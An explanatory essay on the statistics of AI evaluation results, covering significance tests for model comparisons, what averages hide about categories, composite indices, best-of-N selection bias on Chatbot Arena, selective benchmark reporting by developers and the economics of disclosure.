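
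Whether bars show one standard error or a 95% interval matters most when people check if two bars overlap. If two bars of one standard error just touch, the p-value is about 0.16, meaning that equally good models would show a score difference at least this large about 16% of the time. If two 95% bars just touch, Arawjo puts the p-value at about 0.006. Overlapping 95% intervals therefore don't show that two models are equally good, and a gap between standard-error bars isn't enough to establish a difference.

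### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Suppose that model A solves 80% of 500 tasks and model B solves 76% of the same 500. The simplest way to compare them combines the two standard errors:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(1.79² + 1.91²) ≈ 2.6 points

The four-point lead is 1.53 times this error, below the conventional significance threshold of 1.96. Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method for the same situation gives about a 94% chance that A is better. A lead that isn't statistically significant can still be evidence of a real difference, so A is the better choice for someone who has to pick one of these models, other things being equal.

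This calculation ignores the fact that both models attempted the same tasks. A paired test uses it. Tasks that both models solve, or both fail, contain no information about which model is better, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, explains. Only the disagreements matter. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin, and for d tosses the typical difference between heads and tails is √d. The test statistic, from what statisticians call McNemar's test, is therefore

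(tasks only A solved − tasks only B solved) / √d

A solved 400 tasks and B solved 380, so the top of the fraction is 20. The averages don't determine d. If A solved everything that B solved and 20 tasks more, d is 20 and the statistic is 20/√20, or about 4.5. Such a result would be almost impossible by chance. At the other extreme, A could have solved all 120 of the tasks that B failed, and B all 100 of the tasks that A failed. Then d is 220, and the statistic is 1.35, which is unremarkable. The result is significant if the models disagreed on 104 tasks or fewer. (Some researchers subtract 1 from the top of the fraction as a correction, as *LLMAdBench* (2026) does, and this lowers the limit to 92.)

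What is known about similar models can narrow the range. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports that the question scores of frontier models usually have a correlation r between 0.3 and 0.7, because they tend to find the same questions hard. Miller gives the formula for using it:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

A's lead is 1.8 times its standard error if r is 0.3 and 2.8 times if r is 0.7. The lead is probably real, but correlations in the usual range can put it on either side of the threshold, so the averages alone can't show whether it passes.

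Item-level results would settle it, because anyone could count the disagreements, meaning the items that only one of the two models got right. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), a paper about errors spreading between AI agents, gives such counts for models that had to catch errors in 346 items. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 251 and DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 262. From those totals alone, the number of disagreements could be anything from 11 to 179, and the test statistic anything from 3.3 to 0.8. But the paper also reports that Gemini alone caught 39 errors and DeepSeek alone caught 50. With those 89 disagreements, the statistic is 1.2, so DeepSeek's lead could easily be luck.

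To let readers test whether one model's lead over another is significant, a developer could keep individual results private and add one number to its table, the number of tasks both models solved. If A and B both solved 350 tasks, then only A solved 50 and only B solved 30. The test statistic is (50 − 30)/√(50 + 30), about 2.2, so A's lead is significant.

### What an average leaves open about one category

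Suppose a developer reports that 1% of a model's replies were unsafe, and a reader wants to know about prompts on self-harm, which made up 2% of the test. Let u be the unsafe rate in that category, v the rate in all the others, s the category's share of the prompts and r the overall rate. Then

r = s × u + (1 − s) × v

The rate v has to lie between 0 and 1, which limits u:

- lowest possible u = (r − (1 − s)) / s, or 0 if that is negative
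- highest possible u = r / s, or 100% if that is larger

If 1% of all replies are unsafe and 2% of prompts are about self-harm, the unsafe rate on self-harm prompts could be anything from 0% to 50%. In a test of 10,000 prompts, 100 replies would be unsafe and 200 prompts would be about self-harm, and none or all of the unsafe replies could be answers to those 200 prompts. If "1%" is a rounded figure that could be as high as 1.5%, the upper limit is 75%.

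The 50% is an upper limit, not an estimate, because it requires the model to be perfect on everything else. But uneven performance is common enough that the limit deserves some attention. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert et al., 2023) describes a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin, compared with 0.8% of men with lighter skin.

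The limits also matter to anyone whose users send a different mix of prompts from the test's. If half of the messages to a counselling service are about self-harm, the 1% average is compatible with an unsafe reply to a quarter of all its messages. Larger categories have tighter limits, so a category with 20% of the test prompts can't have an unsafe rate above 5%.

One more published figure can narrow the range considerably. If the developer also reports an unsafe rate of 0.8% on everything other than self-harm, then u = (1 − 0.98 × 0.8) / 0.02, or 10.8%. This subtraction is sensitive to rounding. If the 0.8% was rounded from a value between 0.75% and 0.85%, u could be anywhere from about 8% to 13%, even with the overall rate known exactly.

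### Rankings that reverse

An average can even put two models in the wrong order in every category. In this invented example, each model attempted 1,000 tasks:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 640 of 800 (80%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 70% |
| Model D | 180 of 200 (90%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 50% |

Model D scores ten points higher than Model C on both easy and hard tasks, but 20 points lower overall because it mostly attempted hard tasks, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, D would score 65% and C 55%.

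If two models attempt the same items and each item has the same weight for both, a model that leads in every category also leads overall, because each overall score is the same weighted average of the category scores. The overall ranking can reverse when testers collect the models' rates under different mixes of items. For example, customers may give their hardest jobs to the newest model, which then fails more often in daily use than the model it replaced. A tester who discards questions that a model refused also changes the mix. Artificial Analysis avoids this by keeping blocked questions in, which slightly lowers the scores of the models concerned.

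### One number from many benchmarks

A composite index is an average of averages. In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations, with weights from 5% to 15%:

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₉s₉

where each s is a score and each w a weight. Somebody has to choose the weights, and no experiment can show that coding should count for exactly 25% of intelligence.

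Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. With equal weights, its total is 26.0. Two months earlier, Artificial Analysis had weighted roughly corresponding categories at 30%, 20%, 20% and 30%, which would raise the total to 28.1. Those earlier weights would lower the total of a model that was strongest in coding and science.

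Revising the tests changes scores much more. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Opus 5 first with 63 on version 4.1.1 of the index. In September, the same model scored 51 on version 4.3 because the index had become harder. Artificial Analysis (2026) had dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the best models had little room left to improve, and added tests such as GDP.pdf, which requires reasoning over long professional documents and on which the best score was 33.2%. If a test makes up 10% of an index, replacing it with one on which a model scores 33% instead of 90% lowers the model's total by 5.7 points.

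The changes also affected the gaps between models. When OpenAI launched Astra, the index showed "similar performance" to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to an Artificial Analysis account republished by OODA Loop. A day later, on version 4.2, Astra was four points ahead. On version 4.3 it led Sol by six points, 53 to 47, and had drawn level with Claude Fable 5.1, which had led on version 4.2. These comparisons can all be correct, because Astra is better than Sol at some things and worse at others, and its overall lead depends on how much of each kind of work the index contains. In a breakdown by Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra satisfied every criterion on 31% of attempts at GDP.pdf, against 27% for Sol, but scored about 45 points lower on GDPval-AA, a rating of work from 44 occupations.

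A lead of one point on such an index is therefore hard to interpret. Because the index appears in whole numbers, a published lead of one point may be anything from almost nothing to almost two. There is also sampling error, since several heavily weighted tests are small. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks and a weight of 15%, and the hard subset of CritPt, a physics test, has 40 tasks and a weight of 10%. For independent tests, the standard error of the index is

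√(w₁²SE₁² + w₂²SE₂² + … + w₉²SE₉²)

Eight of the nine tests give percentages. For a model that scores about 50% on each, these eight together contribute a standard error of about 0.9 points if repeated runs reduce the error as much as new tasks would, and about 1.5 points if repeated runs don't reduce it at all.

The ninth is AA-Briefcase, with a weight of 15%. Its 91 tasks come from only four business scenarios, so its results could change considerably with a different four. Its scale is also unusual because models earn ratings partly by winning comparisons against each other. A model needs to gain about 133 rating points on AA-Briefcase to gain one point on the index.

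If two models' scores have a correlation of about 0.5, the difference between them has roughly the same standard error as either score alone. A true one-point lead is then about one standard error, or less. The leader still has perhaps a 75 to 85% chance of staying ahead on new tasks of the same kind, but a lead would have to be two or three points to be significant. These estimates are for new tasks, and rerunning the models on the same tasks would change the scores less. Epoch AI publishes a lower and an upper limit for each model on its own composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so readers don't have to calculate this themselves.

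Other figures, such as cost per task, are often more useful to a buyer than a one-point lead. Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on version 4.3, but the average task cost $3.26 with Astra and $7.63 with Fable.

### The case for publishing item-level results

Most of these uncertainties exist only because the individual results are private. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Burnell and colleagues made the best-known case for releasing them. They asked researchers to publish every system's score on every test item, along with information about the items, so that other people could look for patterns the original testers had missed. In one of their examples, an AI system was better overall than six radiologists at screening for breast cancer, but a breakdown of its errors showed that it had missed several cancers that all six had caught. Knowing this, a hospital might use the system alongside a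 radiologist instead of replacing one, which it would have no reason to do based on the overall accuracy alone.

A 2018 analysis found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results, but it covers academic papers, so it is weak evidence about system cards in 2026. More recently, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that judging whether a test measures what it is meant to measure requires item-level evidence. Its supporting archive, OpenEval, contains 10 million responses to 155,000 items from widely used benchmarks, which shows that releasing item-level data on a large scale is feasible for public tests.

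The most serious objection to publishing item-level results is that test items could leak. Artificial Analysis raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 40% to 45% of its index in version 4.3, partly to stop developers from gaming it, and publishing those questions would remove that protection. But most of the calculations above don't need the questions. A file listing an anonymous number for each item, its category, its group and whether each model succeeded would let readers count disagreements, calculate clustered errors and replace the 0% to 50% range with an actual rate. Different developers would have to use the same numbers for the same items, which is a good reason for benchmark owners to assign them.

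A similar file would keep much of the dangerous content unpublished. A developer can report that a model succeeded on item 412 of an exploit test without publishing the exploit. The categories need more care, because a list of the pathogens a model can help with would be useful to people who want to cause harm. Using broad categories or limiting access to vetted researchers would reduce this risk, but would also lose some of the benefit. Burnell and colleagues accept that privacy and practical constraints will sometimes prevent release, but think release should be possible in most cases.

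The work of publishing item-level results is a weaker objection. The developer already has the results, and 1,829 yes-or-no outcomes fit in 229 bytes. Cleaning and documenting the data takes work, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledge, but much less than everyone else would need to repeat the test. Even in 2022, running one model on HELM, a large collection of language tests, took over 4,000 GPU hours or over $10,000 in API fees, according to *tinyBenchmarks* (2024). The same paper shows how item-level results can make later tests cheaper. Its method uses them to find questions that predict performance on many others. From 100 questions, it estimated a model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, with an average error under two points. The method can fail for specialised models, whose strengths don't follow the usual pattern.

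Burnell and colleagues mention that some researchers have a more self-interested reason for keeping results private, which is the fear that others will find flaws in a system or publish a discovery first. Burnell told VentureBeat that AI companies were probably right that secrecy about how they build their models protects their competitive edge, but he worried that the same culture of secrecy would encourage them to hide failures and pick flattering results.

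More data would also bring more false discoveries. Someone who checks 20 categories for a difference between two equally good models should expect about one to look significant at the 5% level. Burnell and colleagues recommend naming the important categories in advance and correcting for the number of comparisons. To check whether the grader was right, an outsider has to read the model's answers as well as the record of successes and failures, and the answers are the data developers have the best reasons to withhold.

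## Correcting for results chosen after the fact

The calculations so far assume that the developer would have published a score whatever it turned out to be. If the developer chose which results to publish after seeing them, the published scores will be too high on average, even if it ran every test properly. The standard error does not account for this, because it describes chance errors in both directions, while selection favours errors that raise the score.

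A developer can choose the benchmarks, model variant, settings and competitors to report after seeing the results, and each choice shows up differently in a published table.

A reader can spot a dropped benchmark by comparing the results table with the developer's previous one or with a competitor's. But a row can also be missing because nobody ran the test or because every model now scores near 100%.

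Developers finish training with several candidate versions of a model, or checkpoints, and usually publish results for only the one they picked, with no sign that they chose among several. Sometimes an odd name reveals the choice. In April 2025, a new Meta model appeared on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operator as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version for human preference. The operator then added the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

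Readers can tell which settings a developer used only if the developer discloses them, as OpenAI does in its footnotes. Chatbot Arena's operator, now called Arena, puts the setting in the model's name. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* has separate entries for Claude Opus 5 at "high" and "max" effort, and for GPT-5.6 Sol with and without OpenAI's own coding harness.

A comparison table can omit a competitor or represent it with an outdated model. It is harder to notice when a company has chosen among a competitor's scores, because the table prints only one and the others are on other pages. For ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's launch table gave Sol's official score rather than the much higher score OpenAI had obtained on the public games with better settings. In other cases, only rerunning the evaluation reveals that a competitor's score was too low.

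### The best of 27 variants

Chatbot Arena shows users two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asks them to vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated D points above another should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the votes between them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of selective reporting on the site, gives the standard error of a rating based on n votes as about 347/√n points, which is 8 points for 1,900 votes.

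Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good variants, waits until each has 1,900 votes, and publishes only the highest rating. Each rating is the same true value plus some noise, and the highest is likely to be the one with the luckiest noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best of N ratings is too high by an average of c standard errors, where c depends only on N:

| Variants tested (N) | c | Average error if the standard error is 8 points |
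|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.5 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 9.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12.3 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 16 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 18 points |

The rating of the best of 27 is therefore about 16 points too high. It could be too low only if all 27 variants were unlucky, which has a chance of one in 134 million. Most of the bias comes from the first few variants, so a developer that tests five already gets more than half of it. (Singh and colleagues use a simpler formula, √(2 ln N), which is an upper limit on c and gives 2.57 for 27 variants.)

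A model with a 16-point lead wins about 52.3% of votes, so hardly any users would notice the difference. The lead matters more for rankings, because models on a leaderboard are often only a few points apart.

If the variants really differ in quality, the highest rating rises further above the average variant, but less of the gain is false. Let "noise" be the standard error of each rating and "real" be the standard deviation of the variants' true ratings. Then, on average:

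- gain of the best measured rating over the average variant = c × √(real² + noise²)
- overstatement of the chosen variant's own quality = c × noise² / √(real² + noise²)

For 27 variants and a standard error of 8 points:

| Real spread | Measured gain | Real gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 16.0 | 0 | 16.0 |
| 8 points | 22.6 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| 16 points | 35.8 | 28.6 | 7.2 |

The developer in the last row has mostly found a better model, so the rating is fairly accurate for the model it released. The rating is still an unfair basis for comparing companies if competitors could enter only one variant each.

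### What happened before Llama 4

Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million Chatbot Arena votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers. The records didn't include private tests, so the researchers also collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, as well as 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's separate leaderboard for images.

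Singh and colleagues admit that asking a model who made it is unreliable. Several of the anonymous models answered that they were ChatGPT, but the researchers attribute these to Arena itself because their names show that they were routers, which forward prompts to other models. The count could be off by a few, but that wouldn't change the conclusion that Meta tested many variants.

The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta tested 27 private variants before publicly releasing one model, which ranked second on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues never saw the private variants' ratings, so they can show that Meta had the opportunity to pick a lucky rating, but not how many points it gained by doing so.

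The paper uses simulations to estimate how much a provider could raise its rating by testing several variants and publishing the best. In one, the variants had an average rating of 1200, and the best of 20 scored about 50 points higher. (A summary box inconsistently gives 100 points for 10 variants.) The 50-point gain implies that the measured ratings had a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each variant had 3,000 votes, noise alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 6 points, and the best variant's rating would overstate its quality by about 3 points. The other 47 points would come from real differences in quality that the simulation assumed. In a second simulation, a provider whose models were weaker on average used this strategy to overtake a stronger one.

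The live experiment is better evidence about noise. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, without telling the operator that they were identical. The copies got ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. If the error bars are 95% intervals, the standard error of the difference is about 15 points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 17.

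They also entered two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which Cohere's internal tests had rated about equally. The variants scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked the two variants. Two pairs are too few to show how large such differences usually are.

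Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and has an interest in the result. They disclose this interest, which doesn't affect the arithmetic of picking the best of N but is a good reason to read the leaderboard operator's reply.

### The operator's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, published under the operator's earlier name, objects that the researchers chose the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. The objection is correct, and it undermines the 50-point figure as an estimate of what any real company gained. LMArena estimates that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the effect falls to zero as new votes arrive.

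The two sides are closer than their estimates of 11 points and 50 or 100 points suggest. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues' formula gives 17.7 points, and the exact value of c gives about 14. Most of the disagreement is about whether to count real differences between variants.

LMArena argues that helping providers find their best model is good, and The Decoder quotes it welcoming pre-release testing that helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences". This is a reasonable defence if the reader cares about voters' preferences, but a variant can be better at winning votes without being better at much else. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, with different shares of it from Chatbot Arena. As the share rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard rose from 23.5%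 to 49.9%, while its score on MMLU, a knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't measure a gain on the real leaderboard. But it does suggest that a leaderboard gain could be narrow, and collecting new votes wouldn't remove such a gain.

LMArena also says that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. That doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that publishes the higher of two ratings benefits from this kind of noise.

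New votes remove the false part of the gain, but perhaps slowly. If the operator adds them to the old ones, a rating that was 16 points too high after 2,000 votes is still about 8 points too high after another 2,000, and 1.6 points too high after another 18,000. If the operator discards the votes from before the release, the bias disappears immediately. Arena did something similar in July 2026, when it limited Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes from 1 July onwards, although that model was already public.

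### What the rules allow now

Singh and colleagues asked the operator to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants a provider can test, for example to three at a time. The operator adopted neither proposal. It promised that if a provider had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the model's rating as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (September 2025) covers more models, marking the rating of any model that had an anonymous test as preliminary, but it requires only "enough fresh votes" without specifying a number.

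The policy Arena (2026) published on 30 April keeps these rules. Any provider may test several variants anonymously, see the results privately and withdraw variants. Arena sets no fixed limit on the number of variants and doesn't publish the scores of those withdrawn. If a model appears on the site before its official release, the provider must now confirm in writing that it will release the same model, which should prevent another case like Llama 4 Maverick.

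Private testing is also common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models. A reader who sees a leaderboard rating in late 2026 still can't tell whether it is the developer's only rating or the best of 27.

### Eight wins out of eight

On a leaderboard, every public model at least faces the same kind of test. In a launch table, the developer also chooses the tests. Suppose that two models are equally good, and that the developer of one compares them on 20 independent benchmarks, with no ties. It then publishes eight. It can show eight wins out of eight whenever its model won at least eight of the 20, and the chance of that is

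1 − (C(20,0) + C(20,1) + … + C(20,7)) / 2²⁰ = 1 − 137,980 / 1,048,576 ≈ 87%

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose which k benchmarks it wins. If the developer had named the eight benchmarks in advance, the chance of winning them all would be 1 in 256, or 0.4%. Even a model that is worse, with a 40% chance of winning each benchmark, could produce the perfect table 58% of the time.

Such a table is therefore very weak evidence if the developer chose the rows after seeing the results. A model that wins 70% of benchmarks is about 15 times as likely as an evenly matched model to win eight benchmarks named in advance, but only 1.15 times as likely to win at least eight of 20. A table with seven wins and one loss looks more candid, but it is also weak evidence, because the developer of an evenly matched model could produce one 94% of the time.

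These figures depend on the assumptions. Real benchmarks overlap, so a model that scores well by chance on one mathematics test may also do so on others, which lowers the 87% towards 50%. Adding competitors lowers it too. With two equally good competitors instead of one, the chance of at least eight outright wins is about 34%, unless the developer also chooses which competitor to leave out.

The size of the leads is more informative than the number of wins. If only noise separates the models, the eight best results out of 20 have an average lead of about 0.93 standard errors of the difference. A developer would need to pick the best eight from about 140 benchmarks to get an average lead of two standard errors. Selection alone could therefore explain eight published leads that are mostly below one standard error, but it could not plausibly explain leads of three or four standard errors. Large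 leads may still be unrepresentative, because the developer may have picked tasks at which its model really is better.

### Do developers choose benchmarks this way?

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) provides the best data on which benchmarks developers advertise. Its dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, covers 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. The announcements for 112 of these releases highlighted at least one benchmark, and together they highlighted 231 different ones. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most common, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the releases analysed, and the tenth most common in 24.5%.

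Developers also disagree about what the same benchmark shows. LiveCodeBench is a coding test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Some listed it under reasoning or agents, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A developer can therefore wait until it has seen its results to choose which scores to publish and what to present them as evidence of.

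These results show that the evidence is fragmented, which makes it hard to compare models. They don't by themselves show that developers cherry-picked, meaning that they left out results because those results were worse. Baack and colleagues studied only announcements, so a benchmark missing from their data may be in the system card. They also had no access to unpublished results. A benchmark may also appear only once for innocent reasons. A video model and a coding model need different tests. More than a quarter of the benchmarks were new in 2025, and one that came out in November had little time to appear in a second announcement that year.

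To show cherry-picking, someone would have to run the omitted benchmarks and find that models do worse against their competitors on those than on the advertised ones. Fragmentation alone doesn't show it, because developers would also report different benchmarks if they chose them at random.

### Which remedies work?

The easiest remedy is to compare two models only on benchmarks for which both developers published results. This removes the worst choices, since a test that one developer picked for its flattering result is unlikely to be in the other's table. In the example with 20 benchmarks, if both developers published only their wins against each other, their tables would have no benchmarks in common.

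In practice, developers report some of the same benchmarks, but not many. If two developers each had a 46.8% chance of including AIME 2025, independently, both would include it only 22% of the time. Even if two models were equally good, a given one would win all of four shared benchmarks one time in 16. Shared benchmarks also aren't necessarily good. Baack and colleagues cite a review which found that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflict with published research. More than 60% of the announcements that mentioned the benchmark came out after that review.

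A fixed suite run by a third party, such as the Artificial Analysis index, works better. Every model takes the same tests, so the developer can't drop those on which its model scored badly or leave out a competitor. The tester can still change the suite later, but it has less reason than a developer to favour one company. A fixed suite doesn't prevent a developer from trying several variants of a model and choosing which to publish. Chatbot Arena was also a third-party test with one scoring method for everybody, and Meta could still try 27 variants on it. A suite therefore needs a rule about private attempts.

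With preregistration, the developer would publish its benchmarks, settings, competitors and rule for choosing the variant before it sees the results. In the example, this reduces the chance of a misleading sweep from 87% to 0.4%. However, it is hard to tell what the developer had already seen, because companies test their models throughout training. A list published the day before launch may only record choices the developer has already made. A more convincing commitment would set out the next release's table when the current one is published, and the developer would give a reason for any later change. Readers can approximate this by checking which rows of the developer's previous table are missing from the new one.

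Arena already applies a version of this rule to public models. Once it starts testing one, it finishes the test and publishes the score. Extending the rule to unreleased variants would solve most of the problem, but it would also reveal companies' unfinished models to their competitors. Publishing only the number of variants and their average rating, without names, would mostly avoid this.

Those two numbers would also make it possible to correct a selected score by shrinking it towards the average:

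corrected score = average + (real² / (real² + noise²)) × (published score − average)

If the variants are equally good, the fraction is zero and the corrected score is the average. If the variants differ by much more than the noise, the score hardly changes. When the ratings are normally distributed and the real spread is known, the correction removes the selection bias on average.

The live experiment allows a rough test of the formula. The identical copies got 1069 and 1052, an average of 1060.5. Subtracting the noise from the variance of the two ratings leaves little real variance, so the fraction is about 0.19. The formula lowers the better rating from 1069 to about 1062, which removes most of an advantage that was entirely luck. For the two variants of the 32B model, the fraction is about 0.79, and the better rating falls only from 1097 to about 1093. Two ratings give a very uncertain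 estimate of the spread, so the method needs more variants to be dependable.

The correction also needs the ratings that developers withdraw. But a reader who knows only that there were 27 variants and that the standard error is 8 points can still say that the published rating is between 0 and 16 points too high on average. If a provider could test only three variants in total, the upper limit would be about 7 points. Without a cap, a reader who doesn't know the number of variants can't calculate a limit, so a cap would be useful even if Arena kept the withdrawn scores secret.

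Medicine has a similar problem, because trials with disappointing results are less likely to appear in journals. Researchers check for missing trials by plotting each trial's estimated effect against its precision. Large trials should cluster near the true effect and small ones scatter evenly on both sides of it, so the plot is lopsided if small trials with poor results are missing. Statisticians can then estimate what the missing trials would have shown.

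These methods need many studies of the same effect, with at least ten as a common rule of thumb, and AI evaluations rarely provide that many. Nearly all the model-benchmark pairs in Reuel and colleagues' audit had results from only one party, and a single point can't show whether a plot is lopsided. Pooling different benchmarks doesn't solve this, because a model's lead in coding and its lead in biology are different effects, and a pattern among them may reflect real strengths and weaknesses. Even with enough studies, a lopsided plot can have other causes, such as small trials that treated sicker patients. Arena doesn't need to infer its missing results this way, because it has already collected the votes on the withdrawn variants and could publish their average.

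## Drawing conclusions from results that were not published

Arena knows which ratings it withheld, but someone reading a system card usually can't tell whether a missing result exists. If a developer reports 20 tests and leaves out a well-known one, it may have disliked the result, or it may never have run the test. How much a reader can conclude from the omission depends mostly on how likely it is that the developer has an unpublished result.

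### Why silence can mean the worst

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the basic argument for treating silence as a bad result. Suppose every developer runs the same test, scores range evenly from 0 to 1, and each developer either publishes its score or says nothing. If readers assume that a silent developer has an average score of 0.5, every developer above 0.5 gains by publishing. That leaves only the bottom half silent, so readers should lower their estimate for silent developers to 0.25. Now the developers between 0.25 and 0.5 gain by publishing, which lowers the estimate to 0.125. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until everyone has published except perhaps a developer with a score of zero, so readers are right to treat silence as the worst possible result.

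The argument needs all of these assumptions:

- The developer has a result, and readers know that it does.
- Publishing is free.
- The developer can withhold its score but can't misreport it.
- The developer always wants readers to believe in a higher score, and readers know this.
- Readers work out what silence implies, and developers expect them to.

Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that publishing has a cost c, measured in points of score, and that developers who score below a threshold t don't publish. Readers then expect a score of t/2 from a developer who doesn't publish. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, the bottom fifth of developers don't publish, and their average score is 0.1. Even when a developer stays silent because of the cost, the silence is therefore evidence of a low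 score, because a developer with a high score would have published anyway.

The assumption that developers want to report high scores often fails for tests of dangerous knowledge. A high score in virology may impress customers but alarm a regulator. If either a very high or a very low score could embarrass the developer, readers can't tell which one it got when it doesn't publish the result.

### When readers don't know whether the test was run

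In 1985 the accounting researcher Ronald Dye worked out what happens if some developers have no result and can't prove it. Let p be the probability that a developer ran the test. The silent developers are now a mixture. A share 1 − p of all developers has no result, and their scores would have averaged 0.5. A share p × t ran the test and scored below the threshold, with an average of t/2. Readers can't separate the two groups, so their estimate for a silent developer is

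[(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

A developer at the threshold doesn't care whether it publishes, so this estimate must equal t. Solving for t gives

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

| Chance that the test was run | Threshold, and expected score given silence | Developers that stay silent | Chance that a silent developer is hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
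| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

If half of developers run the test, a developer's silence lowers a reader's estimate of its score only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.41. A silent developer is more likely than not to be hiding a result only if more than three quarters of developers run the test. These figures are illustrative because real scores aren't spread evenly, but silence still becomes much worse news as the share of developers who run the test approaches 100%.

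Evidence that the developer ran the test is therefore useful. For example, the test may be cheap and automatic, the developer may have reported results from it for its previous model, or an employee may have mentioned it.

### Are readers sceptical enough?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unravelling argument in the laboratory with a simple game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were correct on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A VoxEU article on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence".

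People who read system cards get little feedback of this kind, because they seldom find out what a developer left out. Their trust also gives developers a reason to leave results out. Suppose a share n of readers assumes a silent developer's result is average, the rest reason correctly, and the developer cares about readers' average opinion. Then the threshold is n/(1 + n), even if publishing is free and everyone knows that the developer ran the test. If half of readers are too trusting, the bottom third of developers can stay silent.

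Hearing from a critic as well doesn't necessarily solve this. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, give an example in which a fifth of all results are 9s and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. If an optimist shows only 9s, a pessimist shows only 4s, and each gets the same amount of space, a reader who averages them gets 6.5. Cao and Sun propose giving each side the same number of slots, assigning each slot to a particular result in advance, and leaving it empty if that result is withheld. With 100 slots each, the optimist fills about 20 and the pessimist about 80, and the average is 5. A launch table could similarly keep a row for every preregistered test. But the average is only correct if the developer has an opponent with as many results, which AI companies rarely do.

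*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people can make use of incomplete information about AI systems. Each of 330 participants made ten decisions on each of three tasks, which were recognising skin cancer, approving loans and spotting fake hotel reviews. For every decision, they could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. Three, six or nine of the systems were lemons, depending on the group. Some groups got no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy figure, which was high for all the good systems and a third of the lemons.

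| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a system with high listed accuracy is good | Extra correct answers out of ten, compared with no information |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 67% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 25% | 0.3 (not significant) |

The accuracy figures hardly changed how often people used an AI system, but they helped people pick better ones. Erlei and colleagues conclude that participants used the figures less efficiently when lemons were common, and say that with nine lemons, participants chose lemons 55 percentage points too often. That can't be an excess over the best possible choice. Three of the four systems with high listed accuracy were lemons, so even someone who always picked one of those four would have got a lemon 75% of the time, and the excess over that could be at most 25 points.

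A final group faced nine lemons but had full information, so its members could always find the one good system. They still used AI for only 57.7% of decisions, and as a result got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than they could have.

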